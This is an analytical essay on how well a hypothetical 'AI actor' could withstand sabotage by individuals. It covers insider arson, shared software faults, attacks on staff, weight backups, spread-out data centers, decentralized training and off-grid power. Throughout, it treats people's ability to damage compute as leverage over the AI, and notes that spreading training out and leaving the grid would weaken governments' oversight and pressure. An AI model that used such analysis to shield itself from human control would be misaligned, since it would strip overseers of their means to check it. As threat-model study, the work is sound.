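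However, more attacks of the usual kind wouldn't make much difference by themselves. A thousand attacks as costly as the one in Mesa would do $150 million of damage, or 0.00015% of yearly output in an AI economy producing $100 trillion. Even a thousand attacks costing $300 million each, roughly Tesla's estimate for Grünheide, would cost 0.3% of output. Attacks by individuals would threaten the AI actor's plans only if some were much more destructive than these.

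### What access adds

On April 7, 2026, a fire destroyed a 1.2-million-square-foot warehouse in Ontario, California, but injured no one. A 29-year-old man faces a federal arson charge over the fire, and prosecutors estimate the damage at about $500 million, according to ABC Audio (2026). He allegedly filmed himself inside the building and complained about pay, which suggests that he worked there, although ABC Audio doesn't give his job.

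If the allegation is true, one person with access to a building and no organization behind him did more than 3,000 times as much damage as the attack in Mesa. The alleged damage equals the price of a data center planned for Indianapolis, according to Exame.

A data center burns less easily than a warehouse full of goods, and it usually has better fire protection and fewer people inside. But its contents are much more expensive. $500 million would buy 20,000 GPUs at $25,000 each. With their share of the servers and cooling, these would use perhaps 20 to 40 megawatts, while the new AI sites need hundreds. Losing a large AI site entirely would therefore cost many times as much as losing the warehouse.

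In the earlier example with 20 equal sites, ordinary attacks reduced a year's output by 2.1%. Suppose instead that one insider destroys one site completely and the AI actor needs 18 months to replace it. The actor would lose a twentieth of its capacity for a year and a half, or 7.5% of a year's output, which is more than it would lose in three years of ordinary attacks. With 100 equal sites, losing one for the same period would reduce a year's output by 1.5%.

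Insiders are hard to protect against because a site has to let its staff past the fences and guards. An employee may also know which losses would hurt the owner most. The Amazon plotter told his plan to an informant and then sought help from an undercover FBI employee. Someone who already works at a site may need less help from others, which would give the police fewer chances to hear of the plan.

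But insiders also have strong reasons not to attack. They would lose their jobs, and they would be among a few obvious suspects. Police arrested the Ontario suspect on the day of the fire. Each data center also has few potential insiders because its staff is so small. The Ontario case shows how much damage an employee's access might make possible, but not how often employees would misuse it this way.

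Insiders may also have more leverage than strangers, because their grievances are often specific and the owner can address them. Suppose that each worker at a $500 million site has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of destroying it over low pay. The expected loss is $5,000 per worker per year. If higher pay would remove the risk entirely, an owner who cared only about money would accept an annual raise of up to $5,000 for every worker, provided no cheaper precaution worked as well. This is true even if no worker makes a threat or promises not to sabotage the site. At a $50 billion site, the same hypothetical probability would justify raises of up to $500,000 per worker, although the owner would then certainly look for an alternative, such as automating the jobs.

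An AI actor with no human staff would have no human insiders in the ordinary sense, but people or other AI systems might still have authority to instruct its machines. A person or system with that authority would not have to be at the site, and might be able to affect many sites at once.

### One fault on many machines

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, banks and hospitals around the world lost systems on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Being spread across different countries and companies did not protect the computers, because they all ran the same supplier's software.

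This was an accident, as was the fault that disrupted Microsoft services around the world in November 2026. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials attributed most of the widespread American outages that season to technical problems rather than attacks. But accidents give a rough idea of how far a deliberate fault in the same software could spread. Someone would need access to the software to cause one, either as an employee of the supplier or by breaking in.

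If a software fault stops half of an AI actor's compute for three days, the actor loses 0.41% of a year's output, as much as if one of 100 equal sites were out of action for 150 days. Spreading the same capacity over 200 sites would halve the loss from one damaged site but would not change the loss from the software fault. Owners can reduce the latter loss by running different software at different sites or by updating a few sites at a time, but these measures cost money and slow down useful updates.

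Software failures are usually shorter than physical ones because the machines survive, but this is not guaranteed. American agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI-generated malware against industrial control equipment in the energy, water and agriculture sectors, and listed equipment damage among the possible results, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*. An attack that both spread through software and destroyed equipment could reach as many machines as the CrowdStrike failure and take as long to repair as a fire.

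Until recently, attacks on this scale seemed to require the skills of a state or a professional criminal group, but AI may be changing this. In November 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available AI tool that automates several stages of a cyberattack. It lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to the alert, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Some break-ins went from choosing a target to gaining a high level of access in less than three hours. In one case, attackers who compromised customers of a cloud backup service gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 other organizations.

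In December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI tools had been targeting critical infrastructure and governments worldwide since at least October. It announced no arrests and did not identify the attackers, according to Skinner. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that American officials suspect hackers affiliated with China in several recent break-ins at government agencies, which China denies. These cases therefore don't clearly show what a person without state backing can do. But if state hackers find a tool useful and anyone can obtain it, individuals should be able to do some of the same things.

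Attackers may not be able to do the most damaging things. Breaking into a system to steal data is easier than disabling it for a long time, and most of the ARTEX cases that the FBI described involved access or theft. But the FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 also describes ransomware groups that paralyze companies and cause further disruption across whole industries. Such a group could choose to leave a system disabled instead of demanding money to restore it.

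An AI actor would also have its own AI for defense. The attackers in the FBI's alert mostly used cheap, easily obtained Chinese models. If the AI actor had much more capable systems than the public had, it could find and repair faults before individuals with weaker models discovered them. This advantage would be smaller if it had to keep old software running, or if its systems were so complex that new faults appeared faster than it could find them. Better defense against outsiders would give less protection against a trusted insider who could approve an update.

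Researchers disagree about how much AI adds to terrorism more generally. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Homeland Security News Wire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, which summarizes an article in the journal CTC Sentinel, finds limited evidence that AI has significantly improved terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. The article notes that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated innovations.

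This argument is more convincing for physical attacks than for cyberattacks. A chatbot can advise someone who wants to damage a building, but that person still has to get there and do it. In a cyberattack, the AI can do much of the work itself. Attackers' preference for cheap and reliable technology is also less reassuring once AI tools are cheap and reliable.

### Attacks on the people who run the machines

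So far, the best-known violence against AI has targeted people. On April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilor who supported a data center in his district, and left a note opposing data centers. Police had made no arrest in that case when Exame reported on it in October. Four days after the shooting, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty to federal and state charges, including attempted murder. The attack on Altman's home injured no one (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's house charged with attempted murder*).

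Sabotage of data centers was the most frequent threat in the online posts surveyed in The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), but the recent violence it describes was against individuals. This may be because it is easier to find a person's house than to do effective damage to a data center. The Soufan Center also reports terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's argument that attackers may turn to unguarded local officials as technology executives become better protected. By the same reasoning, an AI actor that made its data centers very secure could increase the danger to the people who work with it.

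Attacks on people, like attacks on buildings, usually do local damage. The Unabomber killed three people and injured 23 over 18 years. An AI actor could replace any technicians a similar attacker killed, although others might resign out of fear.

A few people can sometimes kill many. Breaking Defense (2026) compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. Small groups without state backing carried out both. According to the same article, technical incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons terrorist attacks fail, and better access to information could help attackers overcome them.

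In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for the U.S. Congress, reported that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes this finding alongside interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who had used AI to make their attacks more effective. These findings are limited evidence of what one person can do, because the chatbots produced only plans and Boko Haram is an armed organization. According to the article, the known uses of AI by terrorists have not yet led to the mass-casualty attacks that some experts fear.

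If one person could kill very large numbers of people, spreading data centers out might not protect the AI actor. Suppose that 100 sites each rely on local technicians, and a deliberately spread disease keeps most technicians at every site home for two months. The machines would be undamaged at first, but ordinary faults would accumulate with too few people to repair them. If this gradually reduced working capacity by 20% over the two months, the average loss would be 10%, or about 1.7% of a year's output. The losses would be larger if the workers who supply fuel and spare parts also stayed home, and they would continue beyond the two months if many of the technicians died.

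This would be a common-cause failure that passed through people instead of software. The machines of Cotra's self-sufficient AI would be immune to it. Until AI is self-sufficient, the AI actor would have a strong interest in keeping its human workforce alive, and so would everyone else. Most people who object to an AI settlement on behalf of humanity would presumably not want to kill large numbers of humans to weaken it. The threat would come from the rare person who did, and this person would be very unlikely to accept any concession.

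### How much a lack of disasters can prove

No individual is known to have seriously disrupted AI computing across many sites. This is some evidence that doing so is difficult, but weaker evidence than it appears.

Suppose researchers had a complete list of 100 attacks, none of which had affected more than one site. If each attack had a 3% chance of becoming a much larger disaster, 100 attacks would still pass without one about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The list would therefore be just about compatible with a 3% chance per attack, but also with a chance of one in a thousand, or zero.

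At 100 attempts a year, a 3% chance of disaster per attempt means an average of three disasters a year, while a one-in-a-thousand chance means one every ten years. If each disaster disabled 20% of capacity for 100 days, the expected loss would be about 16% of yearly output in the first case and 0.5% in the second. An AI actor might change its plans to avoid the larger loss but not the smaller one.

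The real evidence is weaker than this imaginary list. It is incomplete, it excludes attacks that the police prevented, and most of it concerns people who attacked power lines with the skills and tools of their time. Future attackers may have better tools and future data centers better protection, so the chance of a disaster could rise or fall. We can also learn little from past attacks about insiders at the largest AI sites, most of which are only a few years old.

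The premise that one person can do only small, local damage seems to hold well for outsiders who attack buildings and power lines. Their attacks could become a thousand times as common and still cost a large AI actor very little. An insider might destroy something enormously expensive, but the damage would probably still be confined to one site. Attacks through shared software or a shared workforce might affect many sites at once. Building more sites could protect an AI actor against attacks on a single site, whether by outsiders or insiders, but would do little against an attack that reached all of them.

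## Backup weights and geographically spread data centers

An attack that damages one building does not affect machines or copies of a model's weights stored elsewhere. The weights are much easier to duplicate than the machines that run the model, because the owner can copy them in about an hour, while a second data center costs roughly as much as the first.

### How little space a model needs

At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes. One trillion is only a round number, since AI companies mostly keep the sizes of their best models secret, but even a file ten times as large would be tiny compared with the hardware needed to run the model. Two terabytes fit on a consumer drive and take 53 minutes to send at 5 gigabits per second. Running the model requires 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, which would cost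 $625,000 at $25,000 per GPU. A company that serves the public needs many thousands more GPUs.

Since copies cost so little, an owner should almost never lose a model for good. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed each year. An owner with one copy would lose the model about once a century. An owner with copies at two distant sites, who can replace a lost copy within a day, would lose the model only if the other copy were destroyed during that day. The chance of this is about one in two million per year.

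The real chance of losing every copy is higher because copies can fail together. Software that automatically repeats every change at every site will also repeat a mistaken deletion, and an insider or a software fault of the kind described earlier could reach all the copies this way. For a few terabytes, the owner can inexpensively keep some copies disconnected, put different people in charge of them, and load them occasionally to check that they work.

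An unfinished training run is harder to protect than a finished model because its weights keep changing. Owners therefore save regular snapshots, called checkpoints. These contain the weights and the training software's running records for each weight, so they are usually several times as large as the finished model. If a fire destroys a site on the 80th day of a run and all the checkpoints were in the building, the owner loses 80 days of work. Saving hourly checkpoints at a distant site would reduce the loss to at most an hour of work, but the owner still couldn't continue until enough other chips were free. For the largest runs, the owner might have to take chips from all its other work.

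### What missing backups cost in Daejeon

The battery fire in South Korea mentioned earlier was in September 2025 at the government's data center in Daejeon. It affected 647 systems and destroyed 96 of them, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. These included G-Drive, where 125,000 officials kept their work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup, reportedly because it was too large. The same space would hold more than 400 models with a trillion parameters each, so size is hardly a reason for an AI company not to back up its weights.

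The other 95 destroyed systems did have backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. But backed-up data can't be used until there is a working machine to restore it to. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that only 4.3% of the systems at the site had a standby server that could take over at once, and that none of the 96 destroyed systems had one. Nineteen systems had a different arrangement that only copied the data. The national system for reporting infectious diseases was down for a month, during which health officials collected reports by telephone and online forms.

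An AI company with backup weights but only one data center would be in the same position as the owners of those 95 systems.

The fire also shows that a rich and technically advanced government can neglect an obvious precaution. An AI actor probably wouldn't forget to back up its own weights, because they would matter far more to it than office files do to a ministry. It might more easily overlook a smaller system that everything else depends on.

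### Every copy is another chance of theft

The main drawback of backups is that each extra copy makes the model more likely to be stolen. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of destruction and a 0.5% chance of theft per year, and the owner replaces lost copies only at the end of the year. A second copy cuts the chance of losing the model from 1% to 0.01% but raises the chance of theft from 0.5% to about 1%. A third copy removes nearly all of the remaining 0.01% but adds another half a percentage point of theft risk, so it is worth having only if losing the model would be more than 50 times as bad as a theft.

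As Thiergart explained in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centers and weights, someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safety training, and the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what. Thieves may also look for the developer's research secrets, some of which are only a few lines of code. These secrets can help a rival catch up and make later sabotage better informed.

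Thiergart used a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. A system at level 1 can resist amateurs at best, level 3 is meant to resist criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is meant to resist a state that makes the developer a priority target. In May 2025, she informally estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, and that some were much lower. The companies may have improved since then, but if her estimate was right, a skilled individual might have been able to breach some of them at the time.

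Even so, theft wouldn't give most individuals much leverage, because they have no data center to run the stolen model on a large scale. The theft would matter more if the thief passed the file to a rival with a data center.

Encryption makes the trade-off easier. If the owner encrypts the backups and keeps the key somewhere else, a thief needs both a backup and the key to use the weights. But the backups become useless if the key is lost, so the owner also has to decide how many copies of the key to keep.

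A few backups add little to the risk that a model in daily use will be stolen, because every site that runs the model already has a working copy. An AI actor that ran its main model at 100 sites would have 100 copies, which would make the model almost impossible to destroy but also hard to keep secret. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Those weights are no longer secret, so there is no need to steal them, and once enough people have downloaded them, nobody can destroy every copy.

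### How many sites must fail

To protect running capacity, the owner needs spare machines as well as copies of the weights. Engineers call a set of *n* sites a *k*-of-*n* system if it has enough capacity when any *k* of them are working.

Take ten equal sites of which the owner needs eight. Each is down 2% of the time, or about a week per year, independently of the others. The owner has enough capacity when none, one or two of the sites are down, and the probability of this is

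0.98<sup>10</sup> + 10 × 0.02 × 0.98<sup>9</sup> + 45 × 0.02<sup>2</sup> × 0.98<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.9991

There are 10 ways to choose one site out of ten, and 45 ways to choose two. The owner is short of capacity the remaining time, about 0.09%, or eight hours a year.

If a common-cause failure also takes down all ten sites 0.2% of the time, the shortfall rises to about 0.29%, or 25 hours a year. This shared failure is a tenth as likely as an ordinary failure at any one site, but it accounts for about 70% of the shortfall.

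| Sites built | Sites needed | Time short of capacity, independent failures only | With the common-cause failure added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 12 | 8 | 0.0002% | 0.20% |

In the second row, the owner spreads out without building any spare capacity, and some capacity is missing 18% of the time, though usually only a tenth of the total. In the last row, going from ten sites to twelve cuts the shortfall caused by independent failures from eight hours a year to about a minute, but the owner still loses more than 17 hours a year to the common cause.

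The same calculation shows how much spare sites help against sabotage. In an earlier example, five successful attacks a year each disabled one of 20 sites for 30 days, and the AI actor lost 2.1% of its yearly output. These attacks add about two percentage points to each site's downtime, bringing it to 4%. If the actor needs only 16 of the 20 sites, it is short of capacity about 0.1% of the time, or roughly eight hours a year. For most of those hours, it is short by just one site.

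Attacks may come in waves, however. If all five happened in the same month, they would disable one more site than the actor could spare. For a month, it would then lose a sixteenth of the capacity it needs, or about 0.5% of a year's output. This is much worse than eight hours, but only a quarter of the loss without spare sites.

The owner can give the four spare sites work that can wait, and interrupt it when other sites fail. An AI actor that can postpone a fifth of its work already has this much spare capacity.

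### Baran's networks

The engineer Paul Baran worked on the same problem at RAND during the Cold War, when he designed communication networks to survive an enemy attack. In *On Distributed Communications Networks*, Baran (1962) advised planners to choose backups that fail more or less independently of one another. If their failures are completely independent, each added element can multiply the system's reliability, which then grows exponentially with the number of elements. The third column of the table shows this effect, but the common-cause failure spoils it in the fourth.

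In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) simulated attacks on a square grid of 324 stations to find out how many links a network needs to stay connected. He defined redundancy level one as the smallest number of links that could join all the stations, so a network at level three has three times as many. After each attack, he counted the surviving stations that could still reach the largest surviving group. Levels of around three or four were enough to keep nearly all the survivors of a very heavy attack in contact, and adding more links helped little. But beyond a certain amount of damage, each network quickly broke up.

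Extra links in a network only help the stations that survive. If an attack destroys half the stations, even a perfect network can connect only the other half. Similarly, good connections between data centers let the surviving sites share the work, but they don't replace the lost chips.

Baran also compared two ways of routing messages. In one, each pair of stations had three separate routes, fixed in advance. In the other, messages could take any route that survived the attack. The fixed routes did much worse, because one broken link closed a whole route. This suggests that data center owners need both spare capacity and the freedom to move work to wherever capacity survives, a freedom that some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf lacked in 2026.

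### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. AWS keeps the zones of a region a meaningful distance apart, but within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can travel between them quickly.

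This distance was too short to protect the zones in a war. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time, according to Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026). Customers' plans for losing one zone no longer worked. Several large banks reported outages, and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem went down. By September, AWS listed all three zones as affected, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

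Most customers eventually restarted in distant regions, as described earlier. Those in Bahrain had some warning, because AWS advised all customers to leave after the first zone failed in March. Most did so before a second zone failed in April and the whole region became unavailable, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). AWS could not recover what the remaining customers had stored there. An attacker who can damage only one site at a time gives the owner a similar warning with each attack.

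Some customers had to wait for repairs because they could not legally move to a working region abroad. Christian explains that banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside the country by law. An AI actor could face the same difficulty if its agreement with humanity confined its compute to sites that people could inspect. It might then have plenty of spare machines at sites it had promised not to use.

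Iran's strikes damaged sites in two countries within days, using weapons that the sites' guards and fences were never meant to stop. A few people without state backing would find it very difficult to disable two zones at once, so zones that failed together in this war might fail separately, or not at all, against weaker attackers. An owner protecting against individuals can therefore probably place sites closer together than the strikes suggest. But the distance needed also depends on how far the damage spreads, and a blackout like the one in Berlin could reach every site in a district.

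Construction has generally continued on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf, despite a state's attacks and a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). But the Emirates are considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt campus across many sites in the country. An Oracle executive interviewed in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) said customers now ask about a "digital embassy", a national cloud that can move to another country without losing its legal status.

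These responses mostly concern where to put data centers and how to back them up. If companies keep building in a place that a state has bombed, occasional attacks by individuals seem unlikely to make them give up larger plans. However, the companies may be counting on the war to end, and EnterpriseAM warns that more strikes could change their minds. The strikes may also have had a bigger effect by helping to delay leasing at the 5-gigawatt campus. OpenAI was due to take a fifth of it, but Tom's Hardware reported in September that nobody had signed a lease, well over a year after the announcement. The strikes can't explain the whole delay, because most of that time had passed before the war began.

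### Why compute is still concentrated

The largest AI sites keep getting larger, despite the clear advantages of spreading out. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the computing hardware at the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, could draw 1,037 megawatts. The next two were xAI's Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

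Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At the prices and power use assumed earlier, the GPUs to fill a 1,037-megawatt site would cost between $13 billion and $26 billion, so an owner who puts that many in one place could lose a lot in a single fire.

The ranking makes compute look more concentrated than it is, because Epoch AI focuses on sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more. It notes that smaller sites are harder to find and can add up to a significant amount of compute. Being hard to find is another advantage of small sites for an owner worried about sabotage.

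Training is the main technical reason for building such large sites. As Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, the chips process a batch of data, improve the weights slightly and share the update before starting the next batch. They do this several times per second, so it helps to have them all in one place with very fast connections.

Electricity supply gives developers a reason to spread out their data centers, because few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run divided among a dozen sites over thousands of kilometers, but forecasts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. Microsoft, Google and others are already connecting gigawatt-scale data centers that could train a model together, according to Epoch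 AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

If companies spread training across data centers in different places to get enough electricity, they will also get some protection against sabotage, which would reduce people's leverage, as described earlier.

### What inference and training lose by spreading out

Inference is easy to spread across data centers. A request needs one copy of the model on one group of chips, and the sites don't have to communicate while they answer. When a site fails, the owner loses the requests in progress there and sends new ones to other sites. Users may wait slightly longer if the new site is farther away. The *k*-of-*n* calculation fits this case well, and the owner can keep serving all requests as long as the remaining sites have enough capacity.

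Spreading ordinary training across several sites, by contrast, can make it less reliable, because all the chips wait for one another and a failure at any site can stop the whole run. A run that needs all ten sites, as in the second row of the table, is stopped 18% of the time. If the same chips were in one building with 2% downtime, the run would be stopped much less often, though a fire could destroy everything.

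Distance also slows training. Sending all the weights of a trillion-parameter model over a 5-gigabit connection takes 53 minutes, as calculated above. If a training step took ten seconds and the sites had to exchange a file that size after each one, the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

### Training at separate sites

Researchers at Google DeepMind reduced this problem by letting the sites communicate less often. In the method of Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, each site starts with the same weights and trains for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved. With *M* sites, old weights θ<sub>old</sub> and new weights θ<sub>m</sub> at site *m*, they calculate the average change

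Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ<sub>old</sub> − θ<sub>m</sub>)

and use it to update the shared weights. Every site continues from the result. In a test with eight groups of chips, this worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

The sites still had to wait for one another at each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version from 2025, divides the weights into fragments, sends them at different times and continues training during the transfer. This removes most of the waiting for data, but a site that fails can still delay the others.

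*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removed that dependence too. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace without waiting for the others. A central program collects fragments of the model's weights from the working learners, merges them, favoring learners that have processed more data, and sends back the result. It can proceed with only one learner, but it waits briefly for others when there is time. A learner that fails drops out, and it can copy up-to-date weights from another learner when it returns.

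The team tested Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures. The simulation had 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training stopped so often that it used only 27% of the available computing time. A version that could continue without the broken chips used 58%. Decoupled DiLoCo used 88% with eight learners and 93% with 16. The trained models were about equally good. With these failures, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text tests when trained with Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 when trained with the ordinary method.

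These were failures of individual chips, and losing a whole site would be a larger disruption. But a learner that loses all its chips at once also drops out without stopping the others. The learners share the central program and other software, though, so some failures could still affect all of them.

When sites run at different speeds, the method can waste computing time or produce a worse model. In a test with two generations of chips, waiting for all eight learners reduced useful computing time to 84%. Never waiting raised it to 100%, but the model's average score on tests with images fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With a short wait, useful time stayed at 100% and the score recovered to 37.0. An owner of mismatched sites can therefore avoid most of the loss, but only with careful adjustment.

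Spreading training across data centers can also save time if it lets the owner use chips that would otherwise be idle. Another test temporarily added 25% more chips at other locations. Decoupled DiLoCo finished 10% sooner, while ordinary training took 7% longer because of the extra coordination.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four regions of the United States was as good as it would have been if trained in one data center. The connections between the regions carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

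At these sizes, distance seems to hardly reduce speed or quality. The results may not carry over to a trillion-parameter model, which is about a hundred times as large and would need faster connections. The Decoupled DiLoCo experiments exchanged every weight once per 24 steps. With ten-second steps, a trillion-parameter model would have to send 2 terabytes every four minutes, which takes about 67 gigabits per second. A large company can afford this between its own sites. Quality may also hold up, because Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the method did better relative to ordinary training as models grew.

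If the method worked at that scale, spreading out training to protect an AI actor from saboteurs could also make it harder for governments and others to see what the actor was training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that AI is easier to govern when training takes place in a few large data centers, which are easy to detect and have few owners.

The AI actor would benefit most in the middle of a large run. Suppose a run needs 100 days on ten equal sites, and an attacker destroys one on day 50. If the other nine continue at 90% of the original speed, the run finishes less than six days late. If all the chips had been in one place, the run would have stopped until the actor freed or built enough capacity elsewhere. In an earlier example, a new site took 18 months.

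During a race between AI actors, even a six-day delay might be too long. Thiergart warned that a developer might fall permanently behind if it were sabotaged once AI systems had begun to do most AI research. She did not know whether this would take a delay of days, weeks or months.

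## On-site power and hardened sites

Spreading data centers out limits how much computing one attack can stop, but distant sites may still share a power grid. Owners can reduce their dependence on the grid by generating electricity at each site. They can also make the sites harder to damage, which matters most for large training sites because losing one would be expensive.

### Three ways to keep the power on

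Most data centers depend on the grid for electricity. Their batteries and backup generators can power them through a blackout lasting hours or days.

A site with both its own power plant and a grid connection can run on either. Suppose the grid is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and the plant is down 4% of the time. If their outages are independent, the site has no power 0.004% of the time, or about 21 minutes a year. A storm that interrupted both the grid and the plant's gas supply would add to this. S&P Global (2026) points out that on-site generation can help against grid disturbances but leaves the data center operator with the plant's cost and the risk of breakdowns.

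A site with no grid connection isn't affected by blackouts elsewhere, and the grid operator can't switch it off. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* describes a 2025 Texas law that lets the state's grid operator disconnect users of more than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress. Leaving the grid would free an AI actor from this lawful form of pressure as well as from some kinds of sabotage. But the site would have nothing to fall back on if its own plant failed.

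| Arrangement | Outside dependence it removes | What the site still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with batteries and backup generators | The grid, for hours or days | The grid in normal times, fuel deliveries, maintenance staff |
| Own gas plant with a grid connection | Dependence on any single supply | Either gas or the grid, spare parts, mechanics |
| Own gas plant, no grid connection | The grid | Gas, spare parts, mechanics |
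| Solar panels and batteries, no grid connection | The grid and fuel | Enough sun, replacement panels and batteries, technicians |

Damage to a public substation, such as the alleged attack in Mesa, could not cut off power to a site in the last two rows. But even the solar site needs workers and factories that make replacement parts. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its cost model that the owner replaces the batteries after 13 years and that the panels last 25. A site like this could operate without outside supplies for much longer than one with a tank of diesel, though not indefinitely.

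One site may use several of these arrangements during its life. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) proposes that developers begin operating off the grid after about 24 months, using gas generators and batteries, and connect to the grid after 48 to 60 months. The owner would then keep some of the generators in case the site had to run alone again.

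On-site plants often consist of many small machines, partly because developers can get them sooner than large turbines. Meta's plant in El Paso will have 813 generators, according to Thomas, so losing one would remove about 0.12% of its capacity. The *k*-of-*n* calculation applies to generators as it does to data centers, and a few spare machines can cover ordinary breakdowns.

### How many AI sites generate their own power

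Very few large sites generated their own power in 2026, although many developers planned to. Thomas, who runs the research firm Cleanview, found 59 American data center projects with plans for about 90 gigawatts of on-site generation, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Only about 2 gigawatts were running in mid-2026, at four projects, and three-quarters of that was at xAI's Colossus sites near Memphis.

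Later and wider counts are similar. By August, Cleanview's total had grown to 97 gigawatts, with 2 online, according to Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity*. In March, the research company BloombergNEF had counted 114 gigawatts of planned gas generation at data centers worldwide, also with 2 running, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

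The two firms disagree more about construction. BloombergNEF found around 7.5 gigawatts under construction, while Thomas found 1.1. Much of the gap may be definitional, because Thomas gets about 7.8 gigawatts when he includes sites where builders have started on the data center but not necessarily on its power plant. He expects a total of 5 to 13 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2027.

The main reason for these plans is the long wait for the grid. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that building a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months, while the grid work takes 5 to 10 years. Some governments also push owners toward on-site power. Since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required large new data centers to provide their own generation, on the site or nearby.

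An owner that leaves the grid to escape one set of officials may still need permits from another. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site, which has a planned 2.45-gigawatt power plant, and Thomas thinks the site will probably miss its 2027 opening date. None of the attacks described earlier is known to have delayed a project of that size.

### What independence costs

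Grid power is usually cheaper than on-site power. Rabobank's *The marathon* (2026) puts the cost of on-site power over the first five years at $107 per megawatt-hour for gas engines and $101 for a combined-cycle plant, which uses the waste heat from its gas turbines to generate more electricity. The average American industrial customer pays about $86 for grid power.

The long-run estimates vary more. Rabobank expects the cost of a combined-cycle plant to fall to about $55 if it runs for 15 years, while engines need a major rebuild about once a decade. Curcio (2026), in *Beyond the Grid*, calculates that a combined-cycle plant produces electricity for $47 but that the complete site pays about $114, compared with $92 from the grid. The $114 includes the standby charges that a site pays to keep the grid available as a second supply.

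Even so, the extra cost is small compared with the revenue from the chips. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an extra $21 per megawatt-hour, gas engines would add about $184 million to its annual bill. Thomas estimates that AI data centers of this size can bring in $10 billion to $12 billion a year, so the extra cost is less than 2% of revenue. For more expensive gas plants, Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* puts the extra cost at 2% to 6% of revenue.

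This would be a lot to pay for protection against sabotage alone. In the earlier example with 20 sites and month-long outages, all successful attacks together reduced a year's output by 2.1%, and on-site power would prevent only some of them. But most owners are paying for on-site power to open sooner, so the protection costs them nothing extra, and it takes away some of people's leverage.

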